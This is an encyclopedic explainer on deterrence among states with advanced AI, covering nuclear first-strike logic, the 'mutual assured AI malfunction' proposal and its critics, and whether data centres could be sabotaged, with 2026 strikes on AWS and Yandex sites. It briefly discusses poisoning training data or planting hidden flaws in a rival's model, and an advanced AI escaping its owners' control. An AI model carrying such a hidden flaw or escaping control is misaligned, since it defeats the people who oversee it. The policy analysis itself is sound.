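# Mutual deterrence among states armed with advanced AI

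## What is deterrence, and why would states with advanced AI need it?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from doing something by changing what they expect to happen if they do it. In international politics, the word mostly refers to preventing an attack by another state without having to fight, especially by having nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and many strategists think this kept them from going to war. A newer debate, which borrows most of its vocabulary from nuclear strategy, is about whether threats could also restrain states that control AI systems far better than people at science, hacking and war.

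### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a car owner who fits a theft-prevention device and leaves nothing valuable on the seats, so thieves look for easier targets. An island state that lines its beaches with mines and anti-ship missiles deters an invasion fleet in the same way.

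Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty that would outweigh the gains from an act even if the act succeeded. Speeding fines work this way, since drivers are able to speed but can be fined afterwards. A nuclear state also relies on punishment if it could not hold its border against a larger army and threatens to destroy the invader's cities in response.

A rough inequality shows where each method bites. Suppose a state would gain $G$ from a successful attack, thinks the attack will succeed with probability $p$, expects to pay a cost $C$ for trying, and puts the value of leaving things as they are at $S$. It attacks if

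$$pG - C > S.$$

Denial lowers $p$ and punishment raises $C$. The term $S$ matters because a threat works poorly on a state that expects to suffer just as much if it holds back.

The two methods also have different targets. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), a mathematical study of how a defender should divide its resources, describes denial as disrupting the attacker's forces ("guns") and punishment as damaging what its civilians value ("butter"). Denial is still useful if deterrence fails, because the power to defeat an attack both influences a rival before a war and helps to fend the rival off during one (*Beyond deterrence*, 2023). Punishment does not undo the damage from an attack, so a rival may doubt that the victim would carry it out.

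Such doubt matters because deterrence depends on what the rival believes. The rival must think the threat is real and know which act would trigger it. Strategists call that act a red line, and a state may declare it openly or imply it. A state may also set out an escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered from mild to severe. This shows rivals what would come next and helps keep a small clash from becoming a large one.

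### Who shoots first

Suppose two states, A and B, each have ten nuclear missiles on open launch pads, and each knows where the other's pads are. Every missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the pad it is aimed at. A can fire seven missiles, send two warheads at each of B's ten pads, and keep three missiles in reserve. Each pad has a 1 per cent chance of surviving both warheads, so the chance that B has no missiles left is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent. B could do the same to A. This kind of attack, meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, is called a disarming first strike.

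Two states can end up in a nuclear war that neither wants. Suppose a nuclear attack is a loss of 100 and continued peace is a loss of zero. If A attacks first, there is a 10 per cent chance that some of B's missiles survive and B fires them back, so A's expected loss is about 10. If A waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that B is about to attack. Attacking first therefore looks better to A once it thinks the chance of an attack by B is more than one in ten. B can make the same calculation, and each state raises its estimate because it knows the other is calculating too. In a crisis, a false alarm on radar might be enough to make one of them attack.

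Now suppose that both states move their missiles to submarines. A can find and destroy perhaps five of B's ten, and the remaining five carry fifteen warheads, enough to destroy fifteen cities. A would now lose nearly as much by shooting first as by waiting to be hit, say 95 against 100. Shooting first would look better only if A were more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming, and even then it would reduce A's losses very little.

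B in this version has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. When both sides have one, they are in a condition of mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. The figures are invented, but the number of missiles is the same in both versions, so the threshold rises from 10 per cent to 95 only because the missiles are harder to destroy. Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. A purely defensive invention can damage it. If A builds a shield that stops the last five missiles, A is again tempted to strike first.

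### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A, whose missiles sat on open pads, was considering a pre-emptive attack, meaning one launched in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual textbook example, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later, even if the rival has no plan to attack anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two such attacks that were considered in the early nuclear age but never carried out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

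In the inequality, both kinds of attack come from a fall in $S$, the value of doing nothing. Before a pre-emptive attack, $S$ collapses within hours because an enemy attack seems imminent, whereas a preventive attacker expects $S$ to decline slowly over years. Hiding missiles removes most of the reason to pre-empt. It does less to reduce the preventive motive, because a state that expects its rival to become more capable may prefer to attack while the rival is still weak.

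### Why AI raises the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Neither definition specifies whom the AI serves. Instruction-following AI matters most for deterrence. It is built to do what its authorised operators tell it, so its power belongs to whoever controls it. A government that wants to fight a war today needs the cooperation of many officers, engineers and officials, any of whom may refuse or leak. With a sufficiently capable instruction-following system, it would need far fewer.

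That power would also be easy to multiply. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI workers turn capital into labour, so a nation's strength, which used to depend on wealth and population, may come to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI.

Even so, states live with rivals that are somewhat richer or better armed. If AI is different, it is because a small lead could grow. The proposed mechanism is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Developers have already handed parts of AI research to AI. Suppose one state is six months ahead of another and both progress at the same speed, so the gap stays at six months. Then the leader automates its research and begins to move ten times as fast. The other state takes six months to reach the point where the leader's acceleration began. In that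 time, the leader makes sixty months' worth of progress at the old rate, which puts it five years ahead by that measure.

The argument depends heavily on the assumed factor of ten. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, which automated researchers cannot produce just by thinking. The acceleration might be much smaller or fade after a few weeks. The state that is behind might also steal the leader's models. But a government planning its own defence cannot count on any of this, and a plausible chance of a large acceleration is enough to make it fear being left behind.

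A state can also lead in AI research without yet having a military advantage. Rivals most fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist the state that held it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military gain from AI, and only the higher one would be that large. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could upset the nuclear balance as well, for instance by locating submarines or by shooting down every missile fired in retaliation.

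They compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Aztecs could not strike Spain, whereas a state with five missiles hidden at sea can strike any country. To neutralize those missiles, the state with superintelligence would have to turn its discoveries into large numbers of working sensors, interceptors and weapons before its rivals reacted.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to fear the leading state's AI project even if it fails. If that state loses control of its AI in the rush to be first, it endangers every other state too.

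### Before and after such AI exists

Much of the debate conflates deterring a rival from building superintelligence with deterring a rival that already has very capable AI from using it to attack or coerce others.

Before superintelligence exists, deterrence means discouraging research. The rival is buying chips, building data centres and training models, much of which it would do anyway for uses such as medicine or office software. A state that wants to stop it has to decide when this work becomes intolerable, and an attack on the project would be preventive, since the rival has not threatened to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, as an answer to this problem. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

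Once a rival has advanced AI, sabotaging its research may come too late. A state would then need to deter the rival from attacking or issuing an ultimatum. As in other cases of deterrence, that depends on whether the state could still do unbearable damage in a second strike after an AI-assisted attack.

The Cold War offers much more encouragement about deterring states from using a dangerous technology than about stopping them from acquiring it. MAD may have kept states from using nuclear weapons, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from acquiring them in 1949 or China in 1964. The American deliberations over China's nuclear programme are a closer precedent for sabotaging a laboratory than MAD is, although Hendrycks and colleagues liken MAIM to MAD. The United States held back from acting against the Chinese programme.

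A state with AGI that is still working towards superintelligence would pose both problems at once, because it would already be a formidable military power and would also be running the kind of project that others might want to stop. Specialists have not settled which stage to worry about most. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, collected by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, discuss whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself, and whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

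### How close the United States and China are

The leading Chinese developers are some months behind the leading American ones. Researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's main AI companies, estimated in October 2026 that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Outside estimates are a little higher. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 model trailed by about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14.

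In hacking, which bears directly on sabotage and war, the Chinese models look weaker than a lag of a few months might suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In an attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

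The gap may now widen. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers) and partly on renting American chips in data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale renting. DeepSeek's researchers thought that a complete end to distillation could increase their lag to nine months. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

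It is much less clear how far China could get without American models to learn from. In a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that counting how many months China is behind is the wrong exercise for anyone who wants American companies to slow down. Some Chinese capability is homegrown and some derives from the United States, so the present lag does not show how fast China would catch up during a slowdown. The published tests also cover only models that outsiders can use, while defence planners on either side would care more about what the other's laboratories have not released.

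## What does the "mutual assured AI malfunction" proposal say?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published their proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

### The argument

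If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state could dominate its rivals, perhaps including those with nuclear weapons. If it loses control, the AI endangers its rivals along with everyone else. Because both outcomes are bad for the rivals, they would probably threaten sabotage or carry it out, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the argument in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

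A rival government therefore has reason to worry whether it thinks superintelligence would be easy or hard to control. It should fear domination if control is easy and an accident if control is hard. Promises from the leading state won't help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) note that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only, and that even allies would have reason to worry about loss of control.

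The argument also depends on AI projects being easy to disable, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they are. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than slow a project down.

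Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if rivals have both the motive and the means, states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". This is mainly deterrence by denial, because a state that expects to lose its project has less reason to start one.

An inequality shows what the rival has to weigh. Suppose the project, if left alone, has probability $a$ of producing superintelligence, and its owner would then lose control with probability $q$. Let $D$ be the harm to the rival from being dominated and $L$ the harm from an AI that nobody controls. Sabotage removes a fraction $e$ of the project's chance of success, and it costs the rival $K$, including whatever the victim does in return. Sabotage is worth it to the rival if

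$$e\,a\,[(1-q)D + qL] > K.$$

If $D$ and $L$ are about equally large, $q$ makes almost no difference, which is why the argument doesn't depend on how controllable superintelligence is. But $e$ and $K$ matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that $D$ and $L$ are both 100 and $a$ is one in five. Sabotage that halves the project's chances is worth 10 to the rival, while sabotage that cuts them by a twentieth is worth only 1. A government could accept everything Hendrycks and colleagues believe about superintelligence and still leave the project alone because it thinks sabotage would achieve too little or risk too much.

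Some critics also question $D$. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the world. They point out that AI may improve without a sudden jump, China might steal an American model, and nuclear forces might survive an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. A reader who defended the proposal in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's post argued more carefully that the motive for sabotage depends on the gap between rivals. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less reason to attack. On this view, stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack too, since it narrows the gap.

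### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's options from quiet to violent:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the other state is building and where the project is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders tamper with the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI performs badly. The usual comparison is with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.
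3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers disable a data centre's cooling, or the power plants that supply it, and accept that the victim will notice.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider war, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal treats physical strikes as a last resort, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) emphasises, and calls for states to develop better cyberattacks so that bombing is less likely to seem necessary.

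Moving up one rung at a time gives the other state a chance to back down. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the attacker may not know whether the milder methods work until it has tried them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.) He also observes that the last rung moves from deterrence by denial, which means wrecking the AI project, to deterrence by punishment, which means attacking other things the rival values.

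Covert sabotage works poorly as a signal. If developers blame a failed training run on a software bug, they lose time but learn nothing about what their rival will do next.

### The earlier call for airstrikes

The idea of bombing data centres to stop dangerous AI was public two years before MAIM. In March 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted states to track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of such chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

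MAIM relies on the same threat as Yudkowsky's proposal, but states make it for a different reason. Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, and he wanted governments to stop treating AI as a contest between nations. Under MAIM, states threaten one another because they are competing, and they can begin without a treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to Yudkowsky's position. Article XII of the proposed agreement permits "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes once diplomacy has failed. Signatories would agree not to obstruct reasonable Protective Actions and would review each one for abuse. The paper acknowledges that the use of force could have been left implicit, as it often is in similar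 agreements, but argues that a clear threat deters better and that written conditions make the threat harder to misuse.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that fear or misunderstanding could turn sabotage into war, so they propose several measures to make the standoff more stable. One is for states to agree not to harden their AI projects against attack. This follows the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Each stayed open to retaliation so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Similarly, a state that buried its data centres might be preparing to build superintelligence where nobody could stop it, and even a rumour of such a plan could provoke an early attack.

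"Superintelligence Strategy" also advises states to build large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war, although an attacker might find it easier to order one.

Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a public chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report whether a site obeys the rules without revealing its secrets. Joint off-switches would let rival states halt a project without attacking it. Governments would also discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

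States wouldn't need to adopt all of this at once. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest form of MAIM needs no new treaty, because states can spy on and threaten one another unilaterally, while more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They doubt that governments will accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, but think the danger of sabotage could be one.

Another part of the strategy is in tension with the advice on hardening. To keep powerful AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as closely as classified intelligence. Better security against thieves would also obstruct a rival government's hackers and insiders. The rival could still bomb the data centre, but it would have lost most of its milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very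 resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on threats of ballistic attack and would be dangerously unstable.

The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilising projects, and the conflict they would cause, "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability they can verify. By comparison, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

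### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether MAIM describes how states will behave or recommends how they should. A reader who defended the proposal in their comments conceded that the paper could have been clearer, then separated the two claims.

The proposal's descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because states can spy on and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and will have a reason to do so if the gap between them grows large. Its normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as circumstances change. For instance, future AI might need fewer chips in one place, or governments might guard their projects more heavily, and states would then have to decide whether to keep the projects open to sabotage.

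Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default and say they are not advocating attacks, but they also tell governments how to maintain it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, has written that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

The difference matters when critics blame MAIM for the danger of war. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues, for example, warned that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. In their view, red lines and inspections make a bad situation less volatile.

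That reply depends on the descriptive claim being true. If states would otherwise have left one another's projects alone, encouraging them to prepare sabotage creates a new danger.

There is still little evidence for the descriptive claim. In 2025, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. One possible answer is that no state has begun an intelligence recursion, so rivals have had nothing urgent to stop.

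Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt the descriptive claim. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop it. Rendall et al. also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Even so, they think a state might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. The claim could therefore be false for years and become true shortly before superintelligence arrived, leaving a state little time to prepare.

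Attitudes may change before that. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a state seeking total power, and argue that norms adapt to strategic conditions and that MAD itself would have sounded absurd in 1930. There are some signs that attitudes are shifting in the United States. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that an Obama-era national security adviser wanted the country to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider striking Chinese data centres. One former official's view is weak evidence about what a government would do, but it shows that the idea is no longer confined to people who work on AI risk.

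### The comparison with MAD

The name MAIM invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list seven factors that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that most of them are missing or doubtful in MAIM.

| What makes MAD work | The difficulty for MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. | AI improves gradually, so a state can creep forward without taking any one step that obviously calls for a response. |
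| The victim can see the missiles coming. | Developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do. |
| The victim knows who attacked. | An AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods. |
| The victim's ability to retaliate survives the first strike. | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable. |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds. | Sabotage might fail, and the owner could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. |
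| Nuclear weapons rarely escape their owners' control. | An advanced AI might act on its own and escape. |
| Both sides understand the situation. | Few governments think in terms of MAIM yet. |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a project as soon as it sees the project as an imminent threat. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it "preemption", although much of it would usually be called preventive attack.

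They argue that MAIM needs neither attribution nor a secure second strike because it does not rely on retaliation. A state that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it. They add that MAD has survived for decades even though real conditions have often fit its assumptions poorly.

The reply deals with some of the seven factors better than others. Under MAIM, states respond to a bid for superintelligence with sabotage, much as they would respond to a nuclear launch with retaliation. A state doesn't need forensic work to learn who owns a data centre it has been watching, and an unfinished AI project leaves the rival able to attack it with hackers or missiles. The objections about attribution and about surviving a first strike are therefore much weaker. The possibility of an AI escaping control strengthens the case for sabotage, because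 it gives other states another reason to want the project stopped.

Second-strike capability still matters indirectly, because a state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival wants to be sure the rival won't respond with a nuclear attack. Its best assurance is having missiles that would survive such an attack and could be used to retaliate.

The remaining objections are as serious for prevention as for retaliation. A state has to recognise a dangerous project, find it and disable it, and its rival has to believe that it will do so. Recognition may be harder than under MAD, because the state has to judge a danger that has not yet materialised rather than respond to a nuclear attack it has just suffered. A commenter who defended MAIM accepted that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make it less stable than MAD, but thought these problems were tolerable while security was poor and there were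 few of the most advanced data centres. The commenter expected that states would eventually have to address them.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

A fairer test would ask what deterrence needs in general, without assuming that it works by retaliation. Abecassis offers one, drawing on earlier scholarship, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. His example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The implicit red line is a large-scale attack on the island, and the threat includes possible military intervention and severe economic penalties. For deterrence to succeed, in his account:

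1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to carry it out, despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain.
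7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides, even if it is not perfectly rational.

In the Taiwan example, only China is being deterred. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each try to deter the other, so the conditions would have to hold in both directions.

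## Could a state stop a rival's AI project by sabotage?

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes the sabotage would succeed, and analysts set very different standards for success. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), counts attacks on American AI development as effective if they delay it by at least six months. Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a delay would be enough. A state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant may be willing to wait, so the threat of sabotage might not deter it unless its project were almost certain to fail.

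To train a leading model, developers run tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. Along the way they save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that let them resume if something breaks. An attacker could corrupt the software, cut off chips or electricity, or wreck the building, but checkpoints limit the damage in each case.

### Cyber sabotage

The main precedent is Stuxnet, which struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The worm made centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

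Stuxnet also had an easier target than a large AI project would be. The centrifuges it attacked were nearly identical and stood in one plant under one operator, while an AI developer may use several kinds of chip in data centres run by different companies. Abecassis expects that operators would notice an attack on their hardware before it reached most of the machines, and could stop it by switching off the power.

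Attackers could instead target the model by corrupting its training data or the software that trains it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would be hard to detect because the results of training are difficult to predict even when nobody interferes. But developers track a model's performance closely throughout training. If it drops, they can return to the last good checkpoint, losing only the work done since then and the time spent finding the fault. If a developer saves a checkpoint every day and discovers the problem after three weeks, the attack has delayed it by about a month.

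The damage would be worse if the corruption didn't show up in anything the developers measured, because every later checkpoint would contain it too. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or just say that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model in war. The project would continue, but it would give its owner less military power, which is what a rival cares about most. Developers could respond by retraining the model from data and code they trusted, but that would take another long training run.

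*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to expect AI companies' lax security to improve. A government that thought a project was vital would guard it much more heavily, and the project could assign large numbers of AI systems to finding and fixing flaws in its own software. Better surveillance would make it harder for a rival to use insiders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that very few cyberattacks have had a large impact, even in wars involving states with leading hackers.

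AI helps attackers too, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. But the project that rivals most want to sabotage probably belongs to the state with the best AI. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the strongest American models were much better at hacking than the Chinese model. If the same gap exists between the models that governments keep secret, Chinese hackers attacking an American laboratory would have weaker tools than the laboratory's defenders.

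### Cutting off chips and power

Blocking a rival's supply of chips stops it from adding more but doesn't affect the chips it already has. This still matters a great deal when other developers are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a record holder that received no more chips would have a quarter of the new record capacity after 14 months.

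The United States can use export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. China has no comparable way to restrict American developers' access, but it could disrupt the factories in Taiwan that make most of these chips. Hendrycks and colleagues include tampering with chip factories among the methods of covert sabotage. A new chip factory takes years to build, so destroying one might slow AI development for longer than destroying a data centre would. It would also harm chip buyers worldwide, and existing data centres would keep running.

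The largest data centres need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of chips and other computing hardware at the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A power cut would stop training but leave the chips intact, so engineers could restart from a checkpoint once the electricity returned. Wrecking a power plant or a large transformer would cause a longer outage, since replacement transformers can take more than a year to arrive. The owner could install generators on site, as some AI developers already do.

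An attacker with nuclear weapons could do far more damage. Delaney notes that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a huge area, and thinks a few such explosions could set American AI development back by years. But they would also cripple much of the country, and the United States would be unlikely to see them as just sabotage of an AI project.

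### What physical attacks did in 2026

Data centres have now been bombarded in two wars. On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

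AWS reported structural damage and loss of power, and water from fire-fighting systems ruined more equipment. The company divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a failure in one should leave the others running. The attack took two of the UAE's three zones offline. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banks and payment services suffered outages.

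Iran struck again a few weeks later, hitting the Bahrain site with drones before AWS could recover. The truce that followed was too shaky for AWS to make repairs safely. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes another strike in early April, after which AWS expected repairs to take several months. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed they had destroyed it.

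The repairs have taken longer than AWS hoped. In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

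AWS's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. Most of them had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Two stopped working and the third was partly disabled, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). A month later, Yandex had restored access to about 97 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest, The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reported. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged hardware could take up to six months, according to Meduza's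 *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026).

Russia's AI developers may have to wait longer than that. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Yandex kept its three supercomputers in the data centres that Ukraine hit. The supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

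Recovery therefore depends heavily on what the victim can buy. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 and can order chips legally, although a shortage may slow even its repairs. If the United States bombed China's data centres and blocked chip exports, China would be in a position more like Russia's.

An AI developer whose data centre was attacked could preserve its work by keeping copies of its model elsewhere, but it might have no second site large enough to continue training at the same speed. A bank that rents space on Amazon's computers needs only a small part of another data centre, so it can move within days if it has backups. If an attack destroyed the AI developer's site completely, the developer might need up to two years to replace it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

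Iran can also reach the UAE and Bahrain much more easily than China can reach the American interior. China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and Americans who saw one coming could not be sure its warhead was conventional.

### Hiding, burying or spreading out the chips

The most powerful data centres are few and easy to find. After New Carlisle, the largest that Epoch AI tracks are Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, at about 824. All three are in the United States. Larger sites are coming, including Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds such sites from public announcements, building permits and satellite images, and can often estimate their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. An intelligence agency could presumably locate them and estimate their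 power more reliably.

Iran found the site of Stargate UAE, part of a huge planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, even though its location had not been public. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that they said showed the site, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

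A state that can't hide its data centres might try to bury them, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take too long. They say that underground construction can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be harder still. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals would have years in which to sabotage the building work.

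The pace of growth supports this argument. Suppose a state designs a bunker to match today's largest data centre, and building underground delays it by three years. If the computing capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would by then be about 35 times the bunker's.

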